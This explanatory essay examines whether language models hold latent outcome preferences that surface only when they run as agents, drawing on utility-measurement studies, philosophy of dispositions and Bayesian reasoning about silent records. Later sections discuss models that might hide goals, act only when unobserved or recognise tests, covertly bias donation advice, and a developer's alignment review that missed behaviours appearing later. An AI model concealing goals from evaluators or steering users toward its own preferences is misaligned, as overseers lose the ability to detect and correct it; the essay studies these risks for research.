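# Do language models' hidden preferences about outcomes show only when the models can act?

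## What chat models prefer and what agents can do

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to answer and continue writing. Most people use them in chat, where the model replies to a message and then does nothing until the next one. The same models also run as agents, with software that lets them browse the web, run code or send email, and take many steps before anyone checks. If a model had goals of its own, beyond the task a user gave it, it could act on them as an agent.

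When researchers ask a chat model to choose between states of the world (lives saved here or there, this policy or that one), its answers mostly form a consistent ranking. Yet when the same model helps somebody with a spreadsheet, it neither mentions that ranking nor works towards the outcomes it ranked highest. The model may have no goals, or it may have goals but little opportunity to pursue them in a chat.

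Here, an outcome preference is a ranking of states of the world rather than of things to say. A latent preference is one that a model has but does not act on in the settings observed so far. "Prefer" means to have a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, and does not imply feeling.

### Measuring a ranking

Most of this research uses a method from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. Some were everyday (receiving a kayak), some were large-scale (an asteroid devastates the Earth), and some concerned AI itself, such as a group of AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. The researchers showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They tested only some of the roughly 125,000 possible pairs,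 using an algorithm that kept choosing pairs whose order was still in doubt.

Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times, with the options in both orders because models tend to favour one letter. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered "A" when $3,000 was option A and a car was option B, and answered "A" again when the options were swapped. It chose $10,000 over the car in either position, and chose the car over $1,000. They conclude that the model gives the same letter in both orders when it is indifferent but has to pick something. Averaging over the two orders turns such replies into an even split.

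The replies then go into a Thurstonian model, which treats the worth of each outcome as a bell curve and not as a fixed number. The curve has a mean μ, the outcome's utility, and a spread σ, which allows for answers that vary from one asking to the next. The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a distance along the standard bell curve into a probability. Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

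Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fall in global poverty has μ = 1.4 and σ = 0.6, and a gift of $500,000 has μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.8. The gap between the means is 0.6 and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, so the model should pick the fall in poverty 14 or 15 times out of 20. If a kayak has μ = −0.2 and σ = 0.8, the model should pick the money over the kayak about 81% of the time, and the fall in poverty over the kayak Φ(1.6), or about 95%, of the time. If the three means and spreads were fitted to other pairs, researchers can test the 95% prediction by asking the model to choose between the fall in poverty and the kayak. If the model's answers had no consistent pattern, predictions for such held-out questions would be poor, however carefully the numbers were fitted.

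Larger models did better on this test. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x). Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity with a simple linear readout, more accurately in larger models, which suggests that the ranking is not just a product of curve-fitting. They also fitted utilities to different numbers of lives and calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny any such preference if asked outright.

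The procedure still works on newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven of them and predicted 94% of held-out choices on average.

### From "A or B" to a free answer

Forced choices might be unrelated to a model's other behavior, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which one painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. They checked how often the free answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The share grew with model size and passed 60% in the largest models. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it was 37%.

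This is evidence that the ranking holds outside the format that produced it. But the fire was hypothetical. The model typed the name of a painting rather than a letter, and in both cases a person had asked it to state a choice. Mazeika and colleagues describe the result as models using their utilities to guide decisions, which is fair if stating a choice counts as a decision. The result doesn't show what a model would do if nobody asked it to choose and saving the painting took many steps.

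### How solid the rankings are

Several later papers have examined whether the rankings are mostly noise, which would leave little to explain. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the same list and turned each into a series of seven versions, with steadily more of whatever made the outcome worth choosing. Models then chose between each version and each of 30 other statements, which stayed fixed. A model with settled values should choose the outcome at least as often each time it improves. On average, that held at every step in only 59.5% of the pairings of a series with a statement. The best configuration, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, reached 80%. GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller Mini version, so size did not help in the way Mazeika and colleagues had reported. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, the smallest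 from 25% to 58%.

The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as failure. Choices still showed a statistically reliable trend along the rungs in 77% of comparisons, though the models ordered nearby rungs poorly.

Averaging can also produce a consistent ranking that the separate results don't show, so a high coherence score after averaging deserves some suspicion. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using six sets of vignettes. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or whether there was a consistent ranking at all, in 26 of 30 cases. Averaging all the results gave four of the five models a neat and almost identical hierarchy that matched none of the separate sets. The car example still suggests that Mazeika and colleagues were right about indifference in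 at least some cases, because GPT-4o's choice flipped sensibly when the price changed.

The evidence on model size is split. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and start work on them. When the tasks were questions to answer, they found fewer cycles in the preferences of the more capable models. However, these preferences were about what to do next, not about the state of the world.

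The broad ordering of preferences probably holds despite all this. Few models, for example, rank a kayak above the end of a disease. The exact exchange rates between outcomes, which caused most of the alarm, are much less reliable.

### What an agent has that a chat window lacks

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and adapt what they do in response. An agentic language model consists of a model and a harness, which is ordinary code that builds the prompts, runs the tools and returns the results to the model. The model in the harness can be the same one that answers questions in a chat window. When that same model behaves differently as an agent, the cause is the harness, the instructions or the situation.

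An agentic affordance is anything in that arrangement that lets a model act on its surroundings. The table lists the main ones. It also includes stakes, which are not strictly an affordance but are usually present when the others are.

| What differs | Typical chat setting | Typical agentic setting | What it could add to pursuing a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Words on a screen | Code, web access, email, payments | A preference can change something without a person carrying it out |
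| Memory | The current conversation | Notes and files that outlast a session | A plan can survive an interruption |
| Length of run | One reply at a time | Many steps in a row | Goals that need preparation come within reach |
| Feedback | Whatever the user types back | The result of each action | The model can drop what fails and try something else |
| Autonomy | The user steers every turn | Permission to proceed alone | Nobody has to agree to the intermediate steps |
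| Stakes | Hypothetical, or left to the user's later decision | Money moves, files disappear | The outcome really depends on the choice |

*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, illustrates the first row with investing, where a chat model can describe a trading strategy and an agent can place the trades. It also distinguishes an agent's tools from its autonomy, which depends on how people configure the system. An agent with a hundred tools can do many things, but it can do little on its own initiative if a human must approve every call.

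Memory and long runs matter most for what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call goal complexity. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) summarises this as the ability to break a large objective into smaller ones and keep adapting the plan over a long time. A model needs something like this ability to act effectively on a preference about global poverty, but not to act on a preference about the next sentence.

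Affordances such as tools help a model pursue any goal, including one a user has just assigned, which complicates using them to look for hidden goals. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, ran the same conversations in two ways. In one, the model exchanged ordinary messages with its counterpart. In the other, it sent each remark as a tool call, received the reply as a tool result, and kept its earlier reasoning in view. The model, the assigned goal and the permitted actions were the same in both. As a buyer haggling over second-hand goods, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash reached its target price in 29% of episodes under the tool arrangement, against 13% when it reasoned in ordinary chat. An agent that pursues something more effectively than a chatbot may therefore just be better at pursuing goals in general, so a higher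 success rate alone does not show that the goal was the model's own.

### Influence through talk

Models can influence outcomes through chat more than the table may suggest. Chen and colleagues also had models try to persuade a simulated person to give part of a $2 payment to charity. In plain conversation, with no tools and no reasoning beforehand, Qwen persuaded the person to give an average of 63 cents. People ask chat models where to donate, whom to hire and which policy to support, and each answer can make one outcome slightly more likely. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' donation advice tended to favour what the models themselves preferred.

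Influence of this kind would be hard to notice. If a model recommended its favourite charity in 55% of conversations where an impartial adviser would do so in 50%, no single transcript would look odd, and the bias would show only in a comparison across a great many. But a model in chat mostly cannot pursue an outcome over time by checking whether its advice worked and trying something else if it did not.

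### Three accounts

Suppose one model, when asked, ranks a malaria programme above a shelter for stray dogs, and another ranks the shelter higher. Each runs as an agent that keeps the books for a small fund, can make payments, and is allowed to work unsupervised. At the end of the month some money is left over, and nobody has told the agent what to do with it.

On the revealing account, the models already had their preferences, and being able to act lets those preferences show. Money should start drifting to malaria in one case and to dogs in the other. Only this account predicts that a ranking measured beforehand, in chat, can be used to forecast which way each model will go, even when the job description changes. The account requires that a goal can exist while guiding nothing (philosophers call such a goal dispositional, and one at work now occurrent). The free-answer results in *Utility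 Engineering* give the account some support.

The creating account holds that the role, the instructions or the pressure of the situation produces the goal. If so, two agents working as bookkeepers for an animal charity should both favour the dogs, and both should switch when moved to a health ministry, whatever they said in chat. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found a similar effect of context on the rankings themselves. They asked five models for the same paired choices while the models were supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no task at all. The broad order barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Mazeika and colleagues had found stable utilities when they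 buried the question in pages of software logs, but the logs had no bearing on the choice, whereas a news article gives the model an audience to write for. If a fictitious writing job can change the value a model places on a life this much, a detailed role with a deadline might change it further. That is an extrapolation, though, and a changed answer doesn't by itself show that the model has acquired a goal.

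According to the ranking-only account, the model ranks outcomes when asked but never acts on the ranking. Either agent still gives the same answer about malaria and dogs, but it leaves the leftover money where it is and takes no step towards the favoured programme, even with the tools, time and permission to do so. This is less odd for a language model than it may sound. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a model that must answer with a single token (roughly, a word or a letter) selects it by the same rule that economists already use to describe choice by utility. Its choices from any one menu therefore automatically fit some utility scale. Consistency from menu to menu is not automatic, so finding it is a real discovery, though only about the model's answers.

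Models' answers also seem to be a poor guide to how they behave in other settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' answers to dedicated preference questions suggested more concern for others, relative to their own payoff, than their choices in strategic games did. When Zhou and Ackerman promised models the outcomes they had ranked highest in return for good writing, the writing did not improve.

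The ranking-only and creating accounts can both be true of one model if its ranking doesn't affect what it does and its goals come from whatever role it is playing. The revealing account is harder to combine with either, at least for the same preference, because only that account requires the model's answers in chat to predict what it does unasked as an agent.

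## Whether a goal that is never acted on can still exist

Most people would say that a parent who wants their daughter to do well at school still wants this while asleep, even though the parent is then doing nothing for her and not thinking of her. For the revealing account to be true, a model must similarly be able to have a preference about malaria that stays inactive while the model fixes somebody's spreadsheet.

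The sleeping parent's desire is dispositional, or standing. It becomes occurrent when it starts to affect what the parent thinks or does, for example when the parent sees a bad report card. An occurrent desire doesn't have to determine what someone does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), someone who gets up to make breakfast while thinking longingly of bed still has an occurrent desire to stay there. A desire can also be occurrent without the person noticing it, as long as it affects their behaviour. A goal could therefore influence a model that never mentions it and mostly does something else.

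The same entry describes the most widely held theory of desire, which allows for desires that aren't being acted on. On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The parent qualifies because he or she would help once awake and given the chance. Some philosophers reply that only occurrent desires are real, and that a standing desire is just a tendency to produce them. But standing desires seem to explain things. Nora, a tea drinker, walks into her boyfriend's kitchen and notices a new tin of tea. She wasn't thinking about tea beforehand, so something already in place must explain why the tin caught her eye, and it is natural to call that a desire. If models have standing goals in this sense, one might expect small signs of them in chat too, perhaps in which details a model picks out of a long document.

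A disposition can exist without being exercised, but only if it would be exercised under some conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Corina, who runs a six-minute mile. That can be true while she is asleep, but not if she wouldn't run one under any conditions.

### Live wires and packed glasses

The obvious way to make this precise is the simple conditional analysis:

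x is disposed to do R in condition C if and only if x would do R if C occurred.

In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek also includes the time in the condition. A wire is live at noon if it would conduct electricity when touched by a conductor at noon. The matching claim about a model is that it has a goal now, in chat, if it would act towards that goal when given tools now.

The simple analysis fails when the arrival of C changes the thing being tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) recounts an example by the philosopher C. B. Martin, in which a dead wire is attached to a device called an electro-fink. The device detects an approaching conductor and makes the wire live before the two touch. The wire therefore conducts whenever a conductor touches it, so the simple analysis wrongly implies that it was live all along. The device can also run in reverse, making a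 live wire dead whenever a conductor approaches. Philosophers call both arrangements finks.

Giving a model a tool can work in the same way. A payment tool usually comes with a system prompt, the standing instructions an operator writes, and the prompt may tell the model that it is treasurer of a malaria charity. The model then sends money to fight malaria. Someone looking only at the payments might conclude that the model had wanted this all along, when it had no such aim until it was given the role. A model that ranks malaria first in chat may also lose that preference if it receives the tool along with the role of a cautious bookkeeper who makes no payment without a signature. A test that changes the role and the tools together can't separate the revealing account from the creating account, whatever the result.

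A mask blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material does not break when struck, but it is as fragile as before. Eric Schwitzgebel's *why i evince no worry about super* (2017) imagines a planet called PureWater, whose inhabitants have made sure that nothing ever dissolves. Membranes close around a sugar cube as it enters the water, or beams of radiation knock each stray molecule back into place. The sugar there is still soluble, so a disposition can exist even if it never has its effect.

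But we know that PureWater's sugar is soluble because sugar dissolves elsewhere. A similar check is unusually easy with language models because anyone who has a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does) can run an exact copy under other conditions, which nobody can do with a parent.

Training is the most likely mask. Developers train chat models to avoid some responses, and a model might have learned to hold back from anything the user did not ask for while keeping a preference it would otherwise act on. But training changes a model's weights, whereas packing protects a fragile glass without changing it, so training may have removed the disposition altogether. The chat transcripts would look the same in either case. Further training might help to tell which happened. If a little of it, with no mention of malaria, brought back a strong tendency to fund malaria programmes,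 the tendency was probably there already. If the researchers had to train the model on examples of funding malaria programmes, that training may have acted as a fink, creating the tendency it was meant to reveal.

A simpler mistake is also possible, which is to see a preference in a choice that has another cause. In David Lewis's example, the Hater of Styrofoam tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears being struck, so the dish breaks when struck, but not because it is fragile. Similarly, an agent might send its money to a malaria charity because that charity came first in the list of payees. Shuffling the list would control for this.

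Lewis also offered a repair for the simple analysis in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), which ties a disposition to some property the object has in itself, such as a live wire's free electrons. The wire counts as live if a conductor's touch and that property would together make it conduct, provided the wire kept the property for long enough. Martin's dead wire correctly fails this test. Schlosser points out in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that masks are still a problem, because the packed glass keeps all its molecular structure and still doesn't break.

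With a model, it isn't obvious which object should keep the property. If "the model" means the weights, no tool or prompt can act as a fink in Lewis's sense, because neither changes the weights. But Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users are talking to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation. A new system prompt can change that entity a great deal, and moving from chat to an agent harness arguably replaces it. The same weights can produce a treasurer devoted to fighting malaria or one devoted to helping stray dogs, depending on the prompt, so it would be odd to say that the weights already have both goals.

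### Having a goal and being ready to form one

In a 1994 paper on belief, Robert Audi drew the distinction needed here, between dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe. Someone who has learned that there are eight planets has a dispositional belief, which they can recall from memory. If asked whether there are fewer than 4,713 planets, the same person will say yes at once, but they probably had only a disposition to believe it until the question led them to form the belief. The boundary is blurry. Some philosophers say a person already implicitly believes whatever they could quickly work out, and quickness is a matter of degree.

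Having a goal is likewise different from being ready to acquire one. A woman who has never thought about golf might become determined to lower her handicap if she moved next to a course. She doesn't want that now, but she has a competitive temperament that would lead her to want it there. Similarly, a model that would form the goal of funding malaria programmes once it had a payment tool does not have that goal while it answers questions in chat.

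A model may already have a goal before it can act, or the setting in which it acts may supply one. Someone deciding whether to give the model a payment tool may find these equally worrying, but the remedies differ. A different setting may be enough to remove a goal that the setting supplied, but changing the job description will probably not remove one the model already had. A goal the model already had should also appear with more than one kind of tool, because the model had it before getting any tools.

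A model that would form the same malaria goal in every role and with every tool is a difficult case. Its rankings in chat would predict its actions as an agent about as well as a standing goal would. Philosophers who accept only occurrent desires already see no difference between a standing goal and a disposition to form one. Audi's distinction might still matter to someone studying the mechanism, but for most purposes it would be reasonable to say that such a model has the goal.

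### What a model would need in order to want something

The argument so far depends on the assumption that language models can have goals. Philosophers disagree about what having a goal requires.

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett judge what a system wants only by its behaviour. On Dennett's version, a system wants something if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) report in *AI Wellbeing* that Dennett also requires this description to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or a designed device would. This requirement is his answer to the objection that even thermometers would otherwise count as wanting things.

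Coding agents meet this standard fairly well. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) note that these agents break a large job into parts, write code, run tests and try again when a plan fails. They add that it is natural to describe this behavior in terms of beliefs and desires, but that the aims come from the user's prompt. An interpretationist can say the agent wants the tests to pass, but this isn't evidence that it had a goal before the prompt.

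The objection they take most seriously is that models' behavior is unstable. A small change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its actions as different means to one end. They suggest that each session may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants only to write a good poem. Alternatively, the varied behavior may all serve a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user.

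Both replies may defend the claim that language models have desires, but they give little support to the revealing account. If every session is a new agent, the one that ranked malaria above stray dogs is gone by the time another gets the payment tool, and any likeness between them has to come from their shared weights. If the deeper goal is to please, the ranking itself may just be an attempt to please. A better reply, at least for outcome preferences, is that the broad order of the rankings is fairly stable. Trhlik and colleagues found that it barely changed between writing tasks, though this doesn't show that behaviour would be as stable as the answers.

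Representationalists hold that a goal must be a state inside the system. According to Jerry Fodor, a theory credits a system with beliefs and desires if it posits inner states that meet three conditions. The states must have content that the world can match or fail to match, they must cause things, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must mostly hold of them. One such generalisation is that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

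Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some agents easily pass the test for having a goal. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a text file of memories and goals, which a language model uses to plan the resident's day. One resident, whose file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and worked the replies into its plans. The sentence in the file had a meaning and caused the behaviour, which was what one would expect from somebody who wanted to give a party.

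This may be a desire. If so, it belongs to the whole arrangement, and the researchers put it there. Deleting the line would remove the desire but leave the language model unchanged. Smallville therefore fits the creating account. The revealing account requires a representation in the model itself. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest looking for dispositional representations in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations, the temporary internal states that a prompt produces.

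A model can represent something without wanting it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Simple classifiers could identify from the model's activations alone whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This is no reason to think the model wanted the board to look that way. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues read from models' activations might likewise represent how outcomes compare without the models wanting any of them.

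The reply is that researchers have complete access to a model's internal states, far more than anyone has to a person's, and can alter a state as well as read it. If they suspect that a state is a desire, altering it has to change how the model acts. Suppose they raised the internal value of the stray-dog shelter. If the model then chose the shelter more often in "A or B" questions, they would have confirmed that the state produces the ranking. If an agent with money to spend also began paying the shelter without being asked, the state would be functioning partly as a desire. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* likewise argues that identifying a belief or a desire from internal states also requires evidence about behaviour.

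### What an experiment could settle

Experiments can test whether a ranking predicts what an agent does without being asked, whether the agent's aim changes with its role, and whether altering an internal state changes the agent's behavior. The results would settle most of the disagreement between the three accounts.

Experiments would not decide whether desire requires feeling. On pleasure-based theories, wanting something to be so means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so. Galen Strawson has defended a theory of this kind partly by imagining creatures who can feel but were never able to act. If Strawson is right, a model could pass every test of action without wanting anything. Chalmers avoids the question by using the term "quasi-desire", which applies to any system whose behaviour can be interpreted as if it had the desire, whether or not it really does. Experiments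 also won't settle whether the weights or the conversation has the preferences, although a researcher has to pick one before deciding what to hold fixed.

Even a claim about behaviour can be so loose that no result would count against it. Milligan argues in *Whimsical Desires* that if the triggering conditions are broad enough, anyone with a desire has a disposition to act on it, because other things being equal they would bring the thing about if they could. Saying that a model "would act if it could" has the same defect. Suppose the bookkeeping agent leaves the spare money unspent. Perhaps it wasn't sure it was allowed to spend it. If it still does nothing when given permission, perhaps it suspected a test. If it still does nothing when every sign of a test is removed, perhaps its training is holding it back. Any of these explanations could be true, but the same reasoning could be used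 to credit the agent with any goal it never acts on.

Lewis dealt with masks by describing dispositions more specifically. The packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but it is disposed to break when struck without its packing. A claim about a model can be equally specific. For example, one could predict that over 200 runs, a model that ranked malaria first will send money to malaria programmes at least 20 percentage points more often than a model that ranked the dogs first, when each has a payment tool, $500 left over, written permission to spend it and no charity named in its instructions. These numbers are invented, and somebody else might choose a different margin, but it is important to choose the margin and decide what counts as acting before the runs begin.

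The list of conditions will never be complete, and it would be unfair to demand that, since even well-established claims in physics often hold only when other things are equal. But if the prediction fails, the model lacks the disposition that the prediction described. Anyone who still suspects a hidden goal then has to say what is masking it and how to remove the mask, and predict in advance what a copy of the model will do without it.

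## How much a quiet chat record counts as evidence

A chat record is quiet about a goal if the people who examined it found no sign of the model acting on that goal. Most chat records are quiet about any goal concerning malaria programmes. How strongly a quiet record counts against a goal depends on how likely such a record would be if the model had the goal, compared with if it didn't.

Let H be the hypothesis that a model has the goal, ¬H the hypothesis that it doesn't, and S a silent record. The probability that the model has the goal and the record is silent equals P(S | H) × P(H). It also equals P(H | S) × P(S). Writing the same two expressions for ¬H and dividing cancels P(S) and leaves Bayes' theorem in terms of odds:

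P(H | S) / P(¬H | S) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(S | H) / P(S | ¬H)]

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone looked at the record, and P(H | S) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. The fraction P(S | H) / P(S | ¬H) is the likelihood ratio. Silence therefore counts against a goal only to the extent that it is more likely without the goal than with it. If silence is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior.

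Suppose the prior probability that a model has the goal is 20%, and a model without the goal would leave a silent record 95% of the time. The other 5% allows for false alarms, such as a reader mistaking a model's short story for a plan. If a model with the goal would leave a silent record only 5% of the time, the probability of a goal and silence is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the probability of no goal and silence is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The posterior probability of the goal is then 0.01/0.77, or about 1.3%. But if a model with the goal would leave a silent record 90% of the time, the posterior is 0.18/0.94, or about 19%, which is less than one percentage point below the prior.

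The 20% is invented, and someone who favours the ranking-only account might start from 2%. They would still multiply their odds by the same ratio, so people who disagree about the prior can agree on how strongly the record counts as evidence.

If seeing a sign would make a hypothesis more probable, not seeing it must make the hypothesis less probable, though perhaps by very little. Econlib quotes a short proof by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which relies on the prior being a weighted average of the probability after seeing the sign and the probability after not seeing it. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false if taken strictly. Anyone who would treat an agent's unprompted payment to a malaria charity as evidence of a goal must also count it as some evidence against that goal when an agent had the same chance and paid nothing.

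### Fossils and fishing nets

The philosopher Elliott Sober used an example from biology in a 2009 paper on absence of evidence. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms must once have existed, but if the species arose separately, there may never have been any. Finding an intermediate fossil would strongly favour common ancestry, but failing to find one favours separate ancestry only slightly, because few animals leave fossils and people have dug up few of those. If there were a 1% chance of finding an intermediate that had existed, an empty search would be at least 99% as probable under common ancestry as under separate ancestry.

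Sometimes the ratio is exactly 1. Suppose that every fish in a catch is more than ten inches long, but anything shorter could swim through the holes in the net. The catch would have contained only long fish whatever was in the lake, so it doesn't favour the hypothesis that the lake has only long fish. The example goes back to the astronomer Arthur Eddington, and Sober treats it as an observation selection effect, meaning that the way people gathered the evidence limited what they could have found.

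A chat model without a payment tool can't pay anyone, whether or not it has a hidden preference, so the fact that none has ever sent $500 to a charity of its choice isn't evidence either way. Chat advice is better evidence, because a model that wanted to fund malaria programmes could recommend them whenever somebody asked where to give. A record of impartial advice would therefore count somewhat against that goal. But Slama and colleagues found bias in donation advice, so the record on advice isn't entirely quiet.

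Silence about everything beyond advice does little to separate the three accounts, since all of them predict it.

### Counting opportunities

A simple model gives a rough value for P(S | H). Let n be the number of conversations that someone examined, o the share of them that offered an opportunity to act on the goal, and r the rate at which a model with the goal would visibly act on an opportunity. The chance that any one conversation shows the goal is o × r. If conversations are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − o·r)ⁿ, and when o·r is small this is close to

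P(S | H) ≈ exp(−n·o·r)

The expected number of visible acts is n·o·r. Suppose there are a million chats (n), one in a million offers an opportunity (o), and the model acts on one opportunity in ten (r). The expected number of acts is then 0.1, and the probability of seeing none is exp(−0.1), or about 0.90. A million chats with no visible act would therefore lower the 20% prior only to about 18%.

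If the model runs as an agent in 1,000 trials that each offer an opportunity (o = 1), and it acts on only one opportunity in a hundred, the expected number of acts is 10. The probability of seeing none is exp(−10), or about 0.00005, and seeing none would cut the same prior to less than one in 80,000. These trials are far better evidence than the chats because o is a million times larger, even though there are a thousand times fewer trials and the model is ten times less likely to act on an opportunity.

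The value of o depends on the goal, though. If one chat in 10,000 asked for advice about giving, a million chats would contain 100 opportunities to steer money towards fighting malaria. With r still at one in ten, we would expect 10 visible acts, the same as in the agent trials. A billion chats would contain 1,000 opportunities even if o were one in a million, so the rarity of opportunities in chat isn't enough to explain a quiet record.

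But n counts only the conversations that somebody examined, and r counts only the acts that the examiner would notice. By a standard sample-size calculation, someone would need to compare about 800 conversations to have a good chance of detecting a bias as small as 55% versus 50% in a model's charity recommendations. Without such a comparison, this bias would go unnoticed even in a billion conversations.

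The formula also treats all opportunities as alike, which they rarely are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead give each query (each message sent to a model) its own chance p of producing some unwanted behaviour. The probability that n queries produce it at least once is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

so the probability of silence is the product of the brackets. Jones and colleagues found that a few queries with unusually high values of p often account for much of the risk. Suppose that ten conversations in a million each have a 1% chance of showing a goal and the others have none. The expected number of acts is again 0.1. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would have only about a 1% chance of including even one of the ten. A researcher who knew which ten they were could run each of them 1,000 times and would expect about 100 acts.

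Their method gets more information from a record in which a behaviour never appears than a count of zero provides. For each test query, the researchers estimated the probability p that the model would produce the behaviour, mostly from the probabilities it assigned to possible words. This let them distinguish queries that nearly produced the behaviour from those that came nowhere close. They then took the ten riskiest queries, plotted −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the share of queries at least that risky, fitted a straight line, and extended it to predict the risk of the riskiest query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse (such as requests for help making dangerous chemicals) came within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also used this method to forecast power-seeking actions. Something similar might work for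 outcome preferences, if researchers could specify which words or tool calls would count as acting on one.

### What zero events can rule out

Doctors face a similar problem when a drug seems to have no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. It also gives the rule of three: if none of n patients had an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

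The 3 comes from finding the rate p at which there is only a 5% chance of seeing no events. The chance of no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. The approximation is good for n above about 30. If none of 1,500 patients has a bad reaction, the true rate is probably below 1 in 500.

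In the example above, 1,000 silent agent trials put r below 0.3%, which rules out the assumed rate of one in a hundred. A million silent chats put the rate per conversation, o × r, below three in a million. Dividing by o gives a limit on r of 3/(n·o), which is 300% when o is one in a million. Since r cannot exceed 100% anyway, the million chats place no limit on how often the model would act if it had the chance.

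The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't when researchers test language models. Suppose a laboratory writes 50 scenarios and runs each one 20 times. If a model nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, the laboratory has closer to 50 trials than 1,000, and the upper limit is about 6% instead of 0.3%. More runs of the same scenarios would hardly lower it.

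A limit for one setting also doesn't carry over to another. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same source, and they warn that tests can miss failures when the source changes. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review, a check for unwanted behaviour and aims, before using it widely as an agent inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviours appeared only in later monitored use, and long runs with network access had been hard to test in so short a time. The absence of those behaviours during a day of testing was therefore weak evidence about what the model would do over weeks of work.

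Concealment is worse, because it can make a sample of any size uninformative. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents report no burglaries with one where only 10% have reported at all. The fuller survey is much stronger evidence that burglary is rare, provided the residents are telling the truth. If a model acts on a goal only when it thinks nobody is checking, perhaps because it recognises tests, then r is close to zero in every trial examined, and 100,000 trials with no sign of the goal provide little more evidence than 1,000.

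### A developer's argument from silence

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) makes an argument of this kind about whether its model Mythos Preview might have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently. The company believed that its earlier models were not good enough at covert action to hide such goals reliably across extensive use. If any of them had been pursuing one, Anthropic would have expected warning signs, and it had seen none. It concluded that its way of building models tends to produce models without such goals, and that this was some evidence about Mythos Preview too.

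In the terms used here, the claim is that P(S | H) was small for the earlier models because n was very large and they could not keep r near zero. This is the right kind of argument, and it is stronger for agents than for chat. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview works extensively as an autonomous agent and has the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company considered, so a lack of opportunity would not explain silence in its work as an agent.

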